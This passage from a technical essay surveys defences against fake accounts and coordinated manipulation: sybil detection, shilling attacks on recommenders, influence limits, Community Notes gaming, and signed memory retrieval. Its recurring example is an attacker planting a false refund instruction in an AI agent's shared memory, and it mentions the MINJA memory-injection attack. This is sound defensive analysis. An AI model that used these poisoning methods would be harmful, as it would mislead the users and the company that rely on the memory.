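Evidence from Tuenti, another social network, is more favourable. There, a related method called SybilRank found large clusters of fake accounts with few links to real users. An undisclosed share of the remaining accounts were also fake, so it is unclear how many SybilRank missed.

Simple checks worked better on Renren. Yang and colleagues flagged accounts if other users accepted less than half of their friend requests and hardly any of their friends knew each other. This caught more than 98% of the fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of real users. An attacker can evade both checks by having fakes befriend each other, but this creates the kind of dense cluster with few outside links that graph methods such as SybilLimit can detect. For example, if real users accept one in ten of a fake's requests, a fake that sends ten requests to real users needs another eight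 accepted by other fakes to reach nine out of 18, or 50%.

### MeritRank: letting trust fade along the way

*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) aims to limit what an attacker can gain from fake accounts, without identifying which accounts are fake. It calls a reputation system sybil-tolerant if the total reputation of an attacker's fake accounts never exceeds a fixed multiple of what the attacker earned through real work.

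They do this by making trust fade with distance. Random walks start from a trusted point and stop at each step with probability α. In one version, each walk counts an account at most once, so fakes gain nothing by sending a walk in circles. The attacker can still arrange fakes in a long chain. With α at 0.4, the value in most of their tests, 60 of every 100 walks that reach the attacker's main account continue to the first fake, 36 to the second and about 22 to the third. Even an endless chain receives only 1.5 times as many visits as the main account. Honest people far from the starting point also receive few visits, because only 22% of walks last more than three steps.

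A second rule reduces an account's score by a fraction β if nearly all the walks that reach it pass through one other account. With β at 0.5, the chain's total falls to 75. This rule would also penalise a new employee known only to their manager. Nasrulin and colleagues write that setting β to 0 eliminates the attacker's gains, but in their formula a β of 0 removes the penalty, so they may have meant 1.

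They tested these rules on three years of posts, likes and votes from the forum of MakerDAO, an online organisation that manages a cryptocurrency. The data covered 2,057 users, and the simulated attacker was one of the ten with the highest reputation. Both rules limited the attacker's gains, but the β rule distorted honest users' scores less. Giving older feedback less weight made the attack more profitable, because the attacker could add new fakes every week.

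Nasrulin and colleagues also conjecture, with supporting examples, that no reputation system can work for any kind of contribution, operate without a trusted party, and fully resist sybil attacks all at once. A company can easily give up the second of these, since its staff already rely on it to run the login system. The limit on fakes is also higher for attackers who have done more real work, so a respected insider starts with a higher limit than a stranger.

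### Which links a workplace could use

A company has several records that could serve as links. A useful link should require a second person to do something they wouldn't do for a stranger. Approving a colleague's work might qualify, but sending an email doesn't, because anyone can email anyone. An outsider can't easily forge reporting lines, because the personnel department records them. However, an employee with no staff has only one such link, so SybilLimit's five-link minimum would exclude most of the company. Counting joint projects as links gives people more of them but divides the company into clusters.

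Even good links offer little protection against hijacking. According to Yu and colleagues, SybilGuard works better against malicious users than against hijacked accounts, because a malicious user has to make real friends, while a hijacked account already has them. They suggest limiting everyone to about 30 links, so that each hijacked account adds at most 30 attack edges. SumUp normally keeps only three incoming links per account, which limits a hijacked account far from the collector to about three votes.

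In the company of 2,000, all 20 of the attacker's accounts belong to people the company hired. Each has a manager, a team and shared projects, so there is no cluster of fakes to find. SumUp could count all 20 votes for the false refund instruction, and fewer than 20 honest employees may know enough about refunds to vote against it. Social graphs are more useful when customers or other outsiders can also register. Someone who buys a thousand accounts for ten cents each and wins the trust of one employee would usually get about one vote in total.

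## Recommender systems: false ratings and limits on each rater's influence

Even if a company can't tell an attacker's accounts from honest ones, it can limit how much each account's opinions count. Designers of recommender systems, which suggest films, products or news stories, have studied such limits since the early 2000s, because most of these systems let anyone open an account and rate things.

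Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts how much someone will like an item from the ratings of people with similar tastes. In a shilling attack, someone creates accounts with false sets of ratings, called profiles, to make the system recommend an item more often ("pushing" it) or less often ("nuking" it).

### How fake profiles push a film

The classic method, called user-user, finds the people whose past ratings most resemble Ana's. It calculates how far each person rated a film above or below their own average, averages these differences weighted by similarity to Ana, and adds the result to Ana's average.

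Suppose Ana's average rating is 3.5 stars. Two honest users, each with a similarity of 0.6 to her, rated a film one star below their averages, so the system predicts 2.5 for Ana. Three fake profiles, each with a similarity of 0.5, then rate the film 1.4 stars above their averages. The average difference, weighted by similarity, becomes +0.33, and the prediction rises to 3.8.

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested such attacks on about a million ratings from 7,463 users of the film site MovieLens. Their fake profiles gave 22 target films the top rating and also rated every other film on the site, to overlap with as many real users as possible. In the cruder attack, these other ratings varied randomly around 3.6, the site-wide average. In the better one, they varied around each film's own average, which many sites publish.

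Lam and Riedl also tested the item-item method, which predicts Ana's rating from her own ratings of similar films. The table gives the results for 100 fake profiles, or 1.3% of the number of real users.

| Method | Fake ratings vary around | Average rise in predicted rating | Target films in a user's top 40, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-user | site average | 0.83 | 0.57 | 10.0 |
| User-user | each film's average | 1.30 | 0.57 | 11.5 |
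| Item-item | site average | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| Item-item | each film's average | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

Even 25 profiles of the better type raised user-user predictions by a full star. Item-item predictions probably moved less because Ana's own ratings still determine them, although fake profiles can change which films look similar. When used to demote films, 100 profiles of the better type cut the target films' appearances in the top 40 by 75% under user-user and 71% under item-item.

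Half of the target films had fewer than 100 honest ratings, so the fake profiles outnumbered the honest raters of those films. False entries among user-contributed memories can also outnumber honest ones on a narrow subject such as refunds. The attacks raised the average prediction error across the whole site by at most 0.023 stars, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy would probably have missed them.

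Weighting raters by trust doesn't necessarily reduce the effect of false ratings. *Is Trust Robust?* compared five ways of adding trust to collaborative filtering and found that trust models could reduce or increase the shift in an attacked item's predicted rating, depending on how the system built them.

### Why some algorithms are harder to move

In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) show that methods like user-user collaborative filtering can keep making the same mistake however much they learn about a user. In their example, attackers supply half the profiles by copying each honest profile and filling in its missing ratings with wrong ones.

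Suppose the system now predicts Ana's rating of a film she will like. Three equally large groups of profiles match her history equally well: honest ones that rated the film, copies of those, and copies of honest profiles that had not rated it. The last group gives the wrong rating, so the system predicts 2/3 instead of 1. This happens for every other film, even after Ana has rated hundreds.

Yan and Van Roy prefer what they call linear algorithms. If a share r of the profiles is false, a linear algorithm's picture of how people rate is a mixture, with weight 1 − r on what it would learn from honest profiles and weight r on what it would learn from false ones. As Ana rates more films, her ratings fit the honest part better and the false part loses influence. Over her first n ratings, the average distortion is at most

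(1/n) ln(1/(1 − r)).

Distortion here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The bound holds because the mixture gives every sequence of ratings at least 1 − r times the probability that honest data alone would. The logarithm of the honest-data probability divided by the mixture's is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − r)) for the whole sequence, and this limit applies to the n predictions combined.

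For example, suppose a system predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time, and attackers then supply 10% of the ratings. The system can keep its accuracy above 75% by requiring each new user to rate at least 21 items before it recommends anything. If attackers supplied half the ratings, the same formula would require about 140 items.

Yan and Van Roy also tested three algorithms on ratings from 5,000 Netflix users, with false profiles making up 10%, 30% or 50% of the data. The linear algorithm and one that becomes linear with enough data stayed within the bound. The third, a nearest-neighbour algorithm like user-user, far exceeded it and was also the least accurate of the three for users with long histories.

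However, the bound covers only the average over many items, so a single item can be distorted by more than the bound. Yan and Van Roy chose this measure because they assumed the operator wouldn't know which products attackers would target. An attacker who cares only about refunds can concentrate all the distortion the bound allows on that topic.

### Forty people and a "Not Interested" button

Attackers don't need fake profiles if a system gives real users a strong enough control. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) studies recommenders designed to keep the share of unwanted videos in people's feeds below a chosen level. The system estimates how likely each user is to reject each video, removes videos above a threshold, and replaces them with videos the user has already seen and not rejected. It sets one threshold for everybody, based on how often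 people click "Not Interested".

A coordinated group can click the button on videos the system considers safe. To bring the complaint rate down, the system has to filter much more strictly for everyone. Other users then see even fewer unwanted videos than promised, but also fewer new ones they would like.

De Toni and colleagues simulated this with data from Kuaishou, a large video platform. About 40 users, 1% of those used to set the threshold, could lower recommendation quality for everyone else by up to 20%, as measured by nDCG, which is higher when the items a user wants are nearer the top of the list. In one test with a group of this size, up to 80% of recommended videos were repeats.

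About eight attackers, each rejecting 10% of the videos they saw, reduced quality by roughly 10% in the worst case, where they knew the system's hidden risk scores. Quality fell by 2% when they simply rejected the most-liked videos. Honest users reject only about 0.002% of videos, so a few determined people can dominate the rejection data.

The group could not suppress a chosen category, though. Rejecting every video with a particular tag reduced that category's exposure no more than rejecting the same number of videos at random, because the system counted rejections regardless of the videos' content. De Toni and colleagues reduced the damage by setting a separate threshold for each user. The designers of a shared memory with a "not helpful" button would face a similar choice between common and separate thresholds, because complaints that raise a common threshold could make the agent discard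 good entries for everyone.

Users can also coordinate without malice. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) finds that users who coordinate to rate minority content can improve recommendations for the people who like it, with very little effect on overall accuracy. A rule that gave coordinated accounts less weight would also reduce these users' influence.

### The Influence Limiter

A company would rather know the most damage one account can do than the average damage across a whole system. It would also want a limit that holds against attacks nobody has tried yet. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, describe the usual alternative, defences without such a limit, as a cat-and-mouse game in which each new defence leads to a new attack.

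*The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) presents an algorithm with a provable limit. It runs on top of an ordinary recommender and gives each rater a reputation, R, based on how much their ratings have improved predictions for a particular user or group. Predictions range from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). A simple form of the algorithm works as follows.

1. A new rater starts with R = e^(−L), where L is a number that the operator chooses. A larger L means a smaller starting reputation.
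2. When the rater rates an item, the recommender calculates how the rating would change the prediction, from p to q. The limiter makes only part of that change. The new prediction is p′ = p + min(1, R) × (q − p).
3. Once the user has tried the item and given their own rating, y, the limiter compares the squared errors before and after the change. The rater's reputation becomes R + (p − y)² − (p′ − y)².

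Suppose the prediction is 0.5 and a rater with a reputation of 0.2 would move it to 0.9. The limiter allows a fifth of that change, so the prediction becomes 0.58. If the user likes the item, the squared error falls from 0.250 to 0.176 and the rater's reputation rises to 0.274. If the user dislikes it, the error rises to 0.336 and the reputation falls to 0.114.

This reputation depends on how much difference each act made, whereas a Beta score counts good and bad acts. A rater who agrees with a prediction that is already correct gains nothing, so copying other people's votes to gain weight, as in the attack on Credence, works much less well. If twenty accounts copy one another, they share the credit for a single improvement. Resnick and Sami also show that rating honestly is the best way for a rater to maximise their influence.

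The proof that one account can do only limited damage has three steps.

- **One rating can't cost more than the account has.** Squared errors lie between 0 and 1, so a full move can add at most 1 to the error. Because the error curve bends upwards, making only a fraction of the move does at most that fraction of the harm. The fraction is never larger than R, so neither is the harm.
- **Reputation therefore never falls below zero.** Each harmful rating subtracts exactly the harm it did, which is at most R.
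- **The final reputation records the net damage.** It equals the starting reputation plus all the error the account removed, minus all the error it added. Since the result can't be negative, the error added can exceed the error removed by at most e^(−L).

If an attacker has n accounts, their total net damage is at most n × e^(−L). The accounts can't create reputation by colluding. For example, if one spoils a prediction and another corrects it, the second gains only what the first lost. The count n must include every account the attacker ever opens, because whitewashing, or replacing a discredited account with a new one, gives the attacker a new starting reputation each time.

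To limit the total net damage from 10,000 accounts to 0.1, the operator needs e^(−L) = 0.1/10,000, so L is about 11.5. A total of 0.1 is small, equal to the damage an attacker would do by moving one perfectly correct prediction from 1 down to 0.68.

The proof counts only the immediate effect of each rating. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), point out that an attacker could also use a rating to make the recommender misread later ratings from honest people, who would then be blamed for the resulting errors. Resnick and Sami leave this threat for later research but consider it serious, because attackers who know the recommender's algorithm can work out the effect in advance.

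### What the limit costs honest raters

An honest newcomer starts with the same tiny reputation as a fake account, so the limiter gives their early ratings little weight. Their reputation can then grow quickly, because a rater with more influence gains more reputation from each correct rating.

In a favourable case, each prediction is at 0.5 before the newcomer rates, the newcomer pushes it fully towards the right answer, and the user confirms that answer. While the newcomer's reputation is small, each such rating raises it by about half. The table shows how long a newcomer would take to reach full influence if the operator limits total net damage to 0.1.

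| False accounts allowed for | L | Starting reputation | Correct ratings needed for full influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3 | 0.005 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 11.5 | 0.00001 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.1 | 0.0000001 | 41 |

Allowing for a hundred times as many false accounts adds only 11 ratings, which is manageable for someone who rates films every week. An employee who corrects the company's memory twice a year would need more than seven years to make even 15 corrections.

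Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that any method that limits n false raters to a fixed amount of total damage must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each honest rater that grows with log n. The difficulty is that some raters build good records by luck. If 10,000 accounts guess at random between two equally likely answers, about 5,000 will get the first question right and about 2,500 will get the first two right. After 13 questions, at least one will probably still have a perfect record. A system that trusted accounts whose first ten answers were correct would trust about ten of these guessers.

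A recommender that is safe against an unlimited number of fake accounts would therefore have to ignore honest raters completely, which would make it useless. Identity checks and the price of an account still matter because they determine how large n might be. A company that can safely assume an attacker will never hold more than 20 accounts can give weight to new employees' ratings much sooner than a public website can for its new users.

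### DSybil: finding a few people with the same taste

In *DSybil* (2009), Yu, Shi and colleagues let an attacker cause some bad recommendations but prove a limit on how many. Their system is for choices such as news stories, where each item is either good or bad for a given user and the user wants to find only some of the good ones.

For each user, DSybil keeps a separate trust score for every voter. Every score starts at zero, so opening a new account brings no benefit. The system can recommend an item if its voters' combined trust reaches a threshold. If no item does, the system picks one at random.

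Suppose the threshold is 1 and Ana likes a randomly chosen story that ten unknown accounts voted for. DSybil divides 0.5 trust among them and then doubles each share, so each account has 0.1. It doubles an account's trust again whenever Ana likes another such story that the account voted for, and halves it whenever she reads a bad one that the account voted for.

If a good story had already reached the threshold, however, nobody gains trust. Ana was already getting enough help to find it, and attackers could otherwise build up trust by voting for stories that were already popular. Yu and colleagues criticise methods that give early voters more credit, as the Influence Limiter in effect does, because attackers can vote first on stories they expect to become popular. They also reject trial periods, since a fake account can behave honestly during the trial and then cheat.

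The guarantee depends on "guides", honest voters who share Ana's taste. Let D be the smallest number of guides who have together voted for a fraction f of the good items. Let p be the smallest share of good items among those on offer at any time, M the largest number of false votes on any item, and W the largest number of honest votes. With the settings Yu and colleagues recommend, the expected number of bad items Ana consumes is at most

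((1 + 2p) / (pf)) × D × log₂(4(W + M)),

with the logarithm rounded up. They prove that no algorithm can improve on the way this grows with D and M. This doesn't contradict Resnick and Sami's result, because DSybil limits the number of false votes on each item and lets the damage grow with its logarithm.

The number of guides stays small if a few people vote far more than everyone else. Yu and colleagues checked this on a year of data from the news site Digg, with about 497,000 users, 36,000 stories and 45 million votes. They assumed that a random 1% of users shared Ana's taste. Fewer than five guides covered 60% of the stories, whereas about 240 guides would have been needed if everyone had voted equally often.

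They then calculated the worst case for someone who reads 20 stories a day from a pool that is half good and half bad. With up to 10 billion false votes on each story, about 12% of the stories read would be bad, even though an average good story had only 1,239 honest votes, about 12 of them from guides. The share of bad stories would fall to 6% if the attack began after Ana had used DSybil for a day, and to 4% if it began after a month. With 1,000 false votes per story, the share would be below 6% from the start. In their experiments without any attack, it was 1.3%.

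These are strong results for a news site, but they offer less protection to the company with 2,000 staff. Suppose its attacker has 20 accounts, no entry gets more than 30 honest votes, and five guides cover 60% of the good entries. If half the entries on offer are good, the formula allows up to 267 bad entries for each employee. A real attack would probably get far fewer through, but one would be enough for the refund fraud to work.

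Some of the assumptions also fit a shared memory badly. DSybil chooses at random when it doesn't trust any item enough, which is a poor way to answer a question about bank accounts. Whether the call-back check still applies is a matter of fact, unlike the quality of a news story, on which people may reasonably disagree. And because each user builds up their own trust scores, an employee can't benefit when a colleague discovers that an account is being used to lie. A company could keep one set of scores for everyone, but it would then have to use someone else's feedback in place of Ana's.

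*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol that limits the damage from each malicious user and protects every group of honest users at once, even when the groups have incompatible preferences. The protocol is for deciding whether to interact with another person, so an operator would have to adapt it to choose entries.

### When nobody learns the truth

The Influence Limiter changes a reputation only after the user has tried the item. This is reasonable for films, because Ana is the best judge of whether she liked one, but other people's false ratings can affect her judgement. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which users shifted their ratings towards the predictions they saw, including manipulated ones. If a false prediction makes Ana rate a bad film more generously, the raters who promoted the film lose less reputation than they should.

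Many entries in a company's memory never receive any such verdict. An entry on how to correct a rare payroll error may sit unused for years, and someone who uses it may not report whether it worked. If the system never scores a contribution, the contributor's reputation doesn't change, and the limit on net damage doesn't cover any harm the contribution causes. An attacker would therefore do best to put false information in entries that nobody is likely to check.

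Delayed scoring causes a related problem, because the proof assumes that the system scores each rating before the account makes the next one. Suppose an account with a reputation of 1 supports three false refund entries on the same morning. Each can do damage of up to 1, so the total can reach 3 before the first customer complains.

The operator could prevent this by making the influence an account uses on one rating unavailable for others until the outcome is known. An account that used all its influence on one entry would then have to wait before supporting another. The limit would hold again, even for entries that nobody ever checked, but honest experts would also spend much of their time waiting. Someone whose early entries never received a verdict would never get back the influence used on them.

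An attacker's influence also depends on who decides whether an entry was right. In the original design, Ana's ratings determine only how much other people influence Ana's recommendations, so an attacker who praises their own accounts gains no influence over other people's recommendations. If a shared memory instead treats any employee's confirmation as the truth for everyone, the attacker's accounts can gain reputation by confirming one another's lies. The operator needs a source of truth that the attacker can't supply, such as payment records or an audit by the finance department.

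### Small favours and one expensive lie

The limit applies to net damage, so an account that has helped can later do harm up to the amount of its past help plus its starting reputation. With L set for 20 false accounts, 15 correct ratings on open questions could give an account full influence. An attacker could earn that influence on trivial matters, as with eBay's one-cent sales, and then use it to support the false refund instruction.

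Squared error gives every subject the same weight. Making a correct prediction completely wrong adds 1 to the total error, whether the subject is the canteen's menu or a customer's bank details. The attacker's account could therefore have a record of helping more than it harmed, even after costing the company thousands of dollars.

An operator can correct for this by multiplying the error by the stakes. If a refund entry counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the system multiplies any gain or loss of reputation on that entry by 100 and limits the account's influence to R/100. The proof still works because the largest possible loss is still no more than the account's reputation. An account that earned a reputation of 1.2 on trivial questions could move a prediction about refunds only 1.2% of the way.

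An honest refund specialist who had earned the same reputation would face the same restriction. They would need about 13 more correct and confirmed ratings on refunds to reach full influence, and the company may not have 13 open questions about refunds. Somebody also has to set the stakes of each entry before the attack. An entry about the format of supplier emails may look trivial, but an attacker could use it to make a fake invoice pass for a real one.

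## Community Notes: counting agreement between people who usually disagree

The Influence Limiter and DSybil use each user's own verdict on an item to determine whom to trust, but people on opposite sides of a political argument may never agree on which claims were right. In Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, volunteers called contributors write short notes that correct misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X displays a note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree both find it helpful. Credence, by contrast, gave the most weight to people who vote alike.

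### How the algorithm scores a note

A contributor can rate a note Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0). The algorithm treats each rating as the sum of four parts:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

Leniency is how generously a person rates notes in general. The viewpoints are numbers, mostly between −1 and 1, that the algorithm calculates from the ratings alone, without any information about people's politics. If two groups regularly rate the same notes in opposite ways, their viewpoints get opposite signs. When a rater and a note have viewpoints of the same sign, the algorithm predicts a good rating whatever the note's quality.

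The note's score is the support that neither leniency nor a shared viewpoint explains, and it normally has to exceed 0.40 before X displays the note. The algorithm chooses the scores, leniencies and viewpoints that minimise the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each score and leniency, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint, so the algorithm explains as much as it can by viewpoint first.

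Suppose 50 raters with a viewpoint of +0.5 all rate a note Helpful. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the note's score when the raters' viewpoints and leniency are already fixed. The paper sets the overall mean and each rater's leniency at 0.17, which leaves 0.66 of each rating to explain. The best fit gives the note a viewpoint of 0.69, which accounts for 0.34 of this, and a score of 0.275, which is too low for X to display the note.

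Suppose only eight people rate the note Helpful, four with viewpoints of +0.5 and four with viewpoints of −0.5. A nonzero viewpoint for the note would raise the predictions for one side and lower them equally for the other, so the best fit sets it to zero. The score then has to account for all the support and comes to 0.66/1.15, or 0.57, which is high enough for the note to be displayed.

This calculation scales the penalty to the number of ratings on the note. X's live version uses the average number of ratings across all notes instead, which lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. If that average is 69, as X's totals for January 2025 imply, the eight votes give a score of 0.29, and the note needs eight votes from each side to pass 0.40. The 50 one-sided votes give 0.27, and even a million would not reach 0.30.

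A large group with a milder viewpoint of 0.3 could raise a note's score to about 0.45 without help from the other side. X also requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side, which would stop this.

### From Birdwatch to the present rules

X, then called Twitter, began testing the programme in the United States in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, a note needed Helpful ratings from 84% of its raters. In *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, compared this rule with the new algorithm.

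Researchers showed Twitter users misleading posts, some with a note and some without, and asked whether the users agreed with each post's main claim. In December 2021, notes chosen by the 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree, compared with 41% for notes chosen by the new algorithm. In a second survey in April 2022, the algorithm's notes made people 26% less likely to agree. The 41% is probably too high because the researchers had used the first survey to choose the algorithm, but the 26% may be too low because the second survey included notes that scored too low for display. In ordinary use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the posts.

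After a first round of scoring, the 2022 algorithm also dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, then scored the notes again. This check used only ratings from a note's first 48 hours, because Twitter published all ratings after that and raters could have passed by copying them. In the pilot, this check and a similar one for note writers removed about half of the raters. Wojcik and colleagues expected the algorithm to resist some kinds of manipulation but did not test this.

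Contributors now need at least six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). New contributors can rate notes immediately but must earn the right to write them. Under a rule Twitter introduced in 2022, this takes a score of five, and people who repeatedly write unhelpful notes can lose the right. Contributors earn points by rating notes that don't yet have a verdict and helping the community reach one, according to Social Media Today. An attacker could presumably earn five points on easy cases, much as eBay sellers built records with one-cent sales.

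X also lets developers enrol programs as AI Note Writers, which can search for eligible posts and propose notes. It offers no similar public interface for rating notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. X tells users that its teams cannot edit notes, but the company now supplies notes as well as the algorithm that selects them.

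### How a minority can hide good notes

Real data doesn't show which notes deserve display or which raters are honest, so *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters with known qualities. It also simulated 1.8 million ratings, matched their pattern to X's data, and ran X's published code on them.

In an ideal test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm hid only 1.3% of the notes that deserved display. With realistic gaps in the ratings, it hid 30% to 40% of those notes in the baseline setting, even though every rater was honest. When honest raters differed widely in leniency, it hid more than 80%.

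Truong and colleagues then added raters who marked good notes as Not Helpful. When about 12% of raters did this every time, without coordinating, the algorithm hid all the good notes and displayed only bad ones. The algorithm's check on raters worked well when fewer raters did this, but beyond 12% they changed the verdicts it uses to check raters.

Saboteurs who targeted only notes leaning one way had to make up about 20% of raters to hide all of those notes, and they barely affected notes leaning the other way. Hiding 90% of the targeted notes took 5% to 19% of raters, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes those raters preferred to rate. On X, 5% of the people who had rated notes by June 2025 would be about 58,000 accounts. An attacker may need far fewer, because only the people who rate the targeted notes matter.

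Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, looked for signs of such behaviour in real ratings. Of 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, 30.2% later lost their status and disappeared. The number of ratings rose by 39% as soon as a note appeared. Raters who usually agreed with the note's writer became more supportive, and those who usually disagreed became more negative.

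When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the opponents' ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. They conclude that polarised rating drives much of the disappearance. But removing critics would raise most notes' scores, and some of the critics may have been right. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from the data whether the opponents' ratings reflect personal bias, honest disagreement or an organised campaign.

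The need for agreement can also keep accurate notes hidden even when nobody attacks. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed all 1.9 million notes up to March 2025 and found that the algorithm leaves too much polarising content without a note. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false election claims it examined (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). That figure alone doesn't measure how often contributors had written a good note that failed to win enough support.

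### Imitating both sides

A single hostile group can hide a note, but it needs apparent support from both sides to promote a bad one. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, show how one attacker can fake that support.

The algorithm estimates an account's viewpoint entirely from its past ratings, so an attacker can choose it. Selvam and colleagues used X's public data to train a small model that predicts a note's score and viewpoint from its text. They then simulated 100 accounts, gave each a target viewpoint, and had it rate 100 existing notes as someone with that viewpoint would. The algorithm assigned these accounts viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4. If accounts from both ends of this range rate a new note Helpful, the algorithm counts their ratings as agreement between opposing viewpoints.

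Selvam and colleagues calculated how many such votes an attacker would need to push recent notes past 0.40. The table gives the share of notes that would need fewer than ten votes, first for viewpoints the simulated accounts achieved and then for the wider range found among real raters.

| Note's score before the attack | Viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated Not Helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
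| Below 0.24 (the median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes short of display) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The attack is cheapest for mediocre notes. A note that people on both sides have already rejected is much harder to rescue.

Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten votes cost $30.50, nearly all of it for ten phone plans at $3 a month. This includes only one month of service, although each account must be at least six months old. But the attacker can use the same accounts to vote on many notes.

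They also found that a Not Helpful vote can raise a note's score. Suppose ten raters at −0.5 rate a note Helpful, which gives it a score of 0.275 by the simpler formula. If someone at −1 then rates it Not Helpful, a shared viewpoint no longer explains the support, because the person furthest to that side dislikes the note. The algorithm attributes the support to the note itself, and the score rises to 0.50. A Helpful vote from the same person would have raised it only to 0.33. With X's fixed penalty, the Not Helpful vote would add less than 0.01 to the score of a note with so few ratings, but that is still slightly more than a Helpful vote would add.

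### How X has responded

X already had several safeguards besides the core algorithm. It looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way and can discard their ratings. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both safeguards make it harder to reuse a group of accounts. The requirement for four Helpful ratings from each side does little to stop the attacker, whose accounts already imitate both sides.

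After the study, X added a check that uses only ratings it has asked contributors to give. If a note's score from these ratings differs too much from its score from all ratings, X doesn't display the note. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, raising the cost to about $3,000 a note. They don't report how well the check has worked against real attacks.

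### Which memory entries it could suit

A shared memory could have employees rate its entries and use the same scores to decide which ones the agent may retrieve. This would suit guidance that departments persistently disagree about. For example, sales staff may favour generous refunds while finance staff favour strict limits. An entry on handling late returns that both groups find helpful is probably more workable than one with twice as many votes from sales alone.

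But the method needs many ratings. Even on X, 88% of notes in January 2025 were still waiting for enough ratings or agreement, and Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours for the notes that X displays. Most entries in a company's memory, like most files in Credence, would attract few or no votes.

The algorithm also needs a stable division of opinion. X uses a single viewpoint number because one political divide explains most of the disagreement among its users. Selvam and colleagues warn that adding more dimensions could lead the algorithm to bridge differences in tone or humour instead. If a company's staff have no lasting division, everyone's viewpoint number will be close to zero and the score will depend almost entirely on the share of Helpful votes. Under the simpler formula, an entry then passes 0.40 when slightly more than 80% of its raters approve, which is close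 to the rule Twitter abandoned. The attacker with 20 accounts could get the false refund instruction approved if no more than four colleagues objected.

A real division between sales and finance would help only until the attacker learned to imitate it. In the simpler calculation, four accounts that had voted like sales staff and four that had voted like finance staff would be enough, leaving the attacker with twelve unused accounts. Real agreement between departments can also mislead if everyone relied on the same mistaken email.

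Some true entries would never get support from both sides, because only one group can judge them. Suppose six people in finance know that the call-back check for refunds still applies, and all approve an entry saying so. Sales staff don't know the rule, so they ignore the entry or mark it Not Helpful because the check slows them down. The entry's score stays below 0.40, so the agent never retrieves the correction that could have stopped the fraud.

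## SMSR and MemShield: signed entries, random sampling and signs of coordination

Two defences from 2026 don't need the user ratings that Community Notes depends on. They act when the agent retrieves entries for a question, using information the system already has, such as how many entries it found and which accounts wrote them.

*SMSR* (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval; Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which a server signs every entry and the agent answers each question several times from random samples of the entries it retrieves. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) instead checks the retrieved entries for groups that seem to come from one coordinated attack.

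### What a signature proves

When the agent stores an entry in the normal way, SMSR's server uses a secret key to compute a tag from the text, the session and the time. At retrieval, the system ignores any entry without a valid tag. Someone who reaches the database another way, for example through a misconfigured backup, can add entries but can't produce valid tags. In Sharma's tests, such entries changed the agent's answer in 93% to 100% of scenarios without a defence and in none with signatures.

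An authenticated attacker's entries get valid tags like everyone else's. In an attack like MINJA, the agent itself writes the misleading record, so the server signs that too. With signatures alone, attacks through ordinary accounts still succeeded in 93% to 100% of scenarios. Signatures do leave a reliable log that helps an operator find and remove an attacker's entries later.

Sharma recommends replacing the key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates every older entry. A company that wanted to keep its memory would have to re-sign the old entries, including any false ones nobody had noticed.

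### Can a filter manage without knowing the source?

Sharma also offers a theorem to show that signing is necessary. According to the theorem, an attacker can always write a false entry that gets past a fixed filter if the filter reads only the entry and the question. The proof assumes that for any question there is a fluent text whose embedding lies close to the question's. The attacker adds a false claim to that text, and the filter admits it.

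The last step doesn't follow, because being close to the question gets an entry retrieved but doesn't guarantee that it passes every possible filter. A filter that rejects everything admits no false entries, and if a filter accepts only sentences from an approved policy manual, the only false entries it admits are the manual's mistakes.

The argument holds if the filter has to accept ordinary honest entries and has no other way to check the facts. An entry that gives a spending limit of $50,000 reads just like one that gives $5,000, so a filter that can't look up the limit can't tell which is correct. Sharma's comparison filter, which looked for suspicious words, unusual text and off-topic content, admitted the false entries written to evade it in all 15 scenarios. But knowing the source wouldn't show which limit is correct either if the source is a dishonest employee.

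### Answering from random samples

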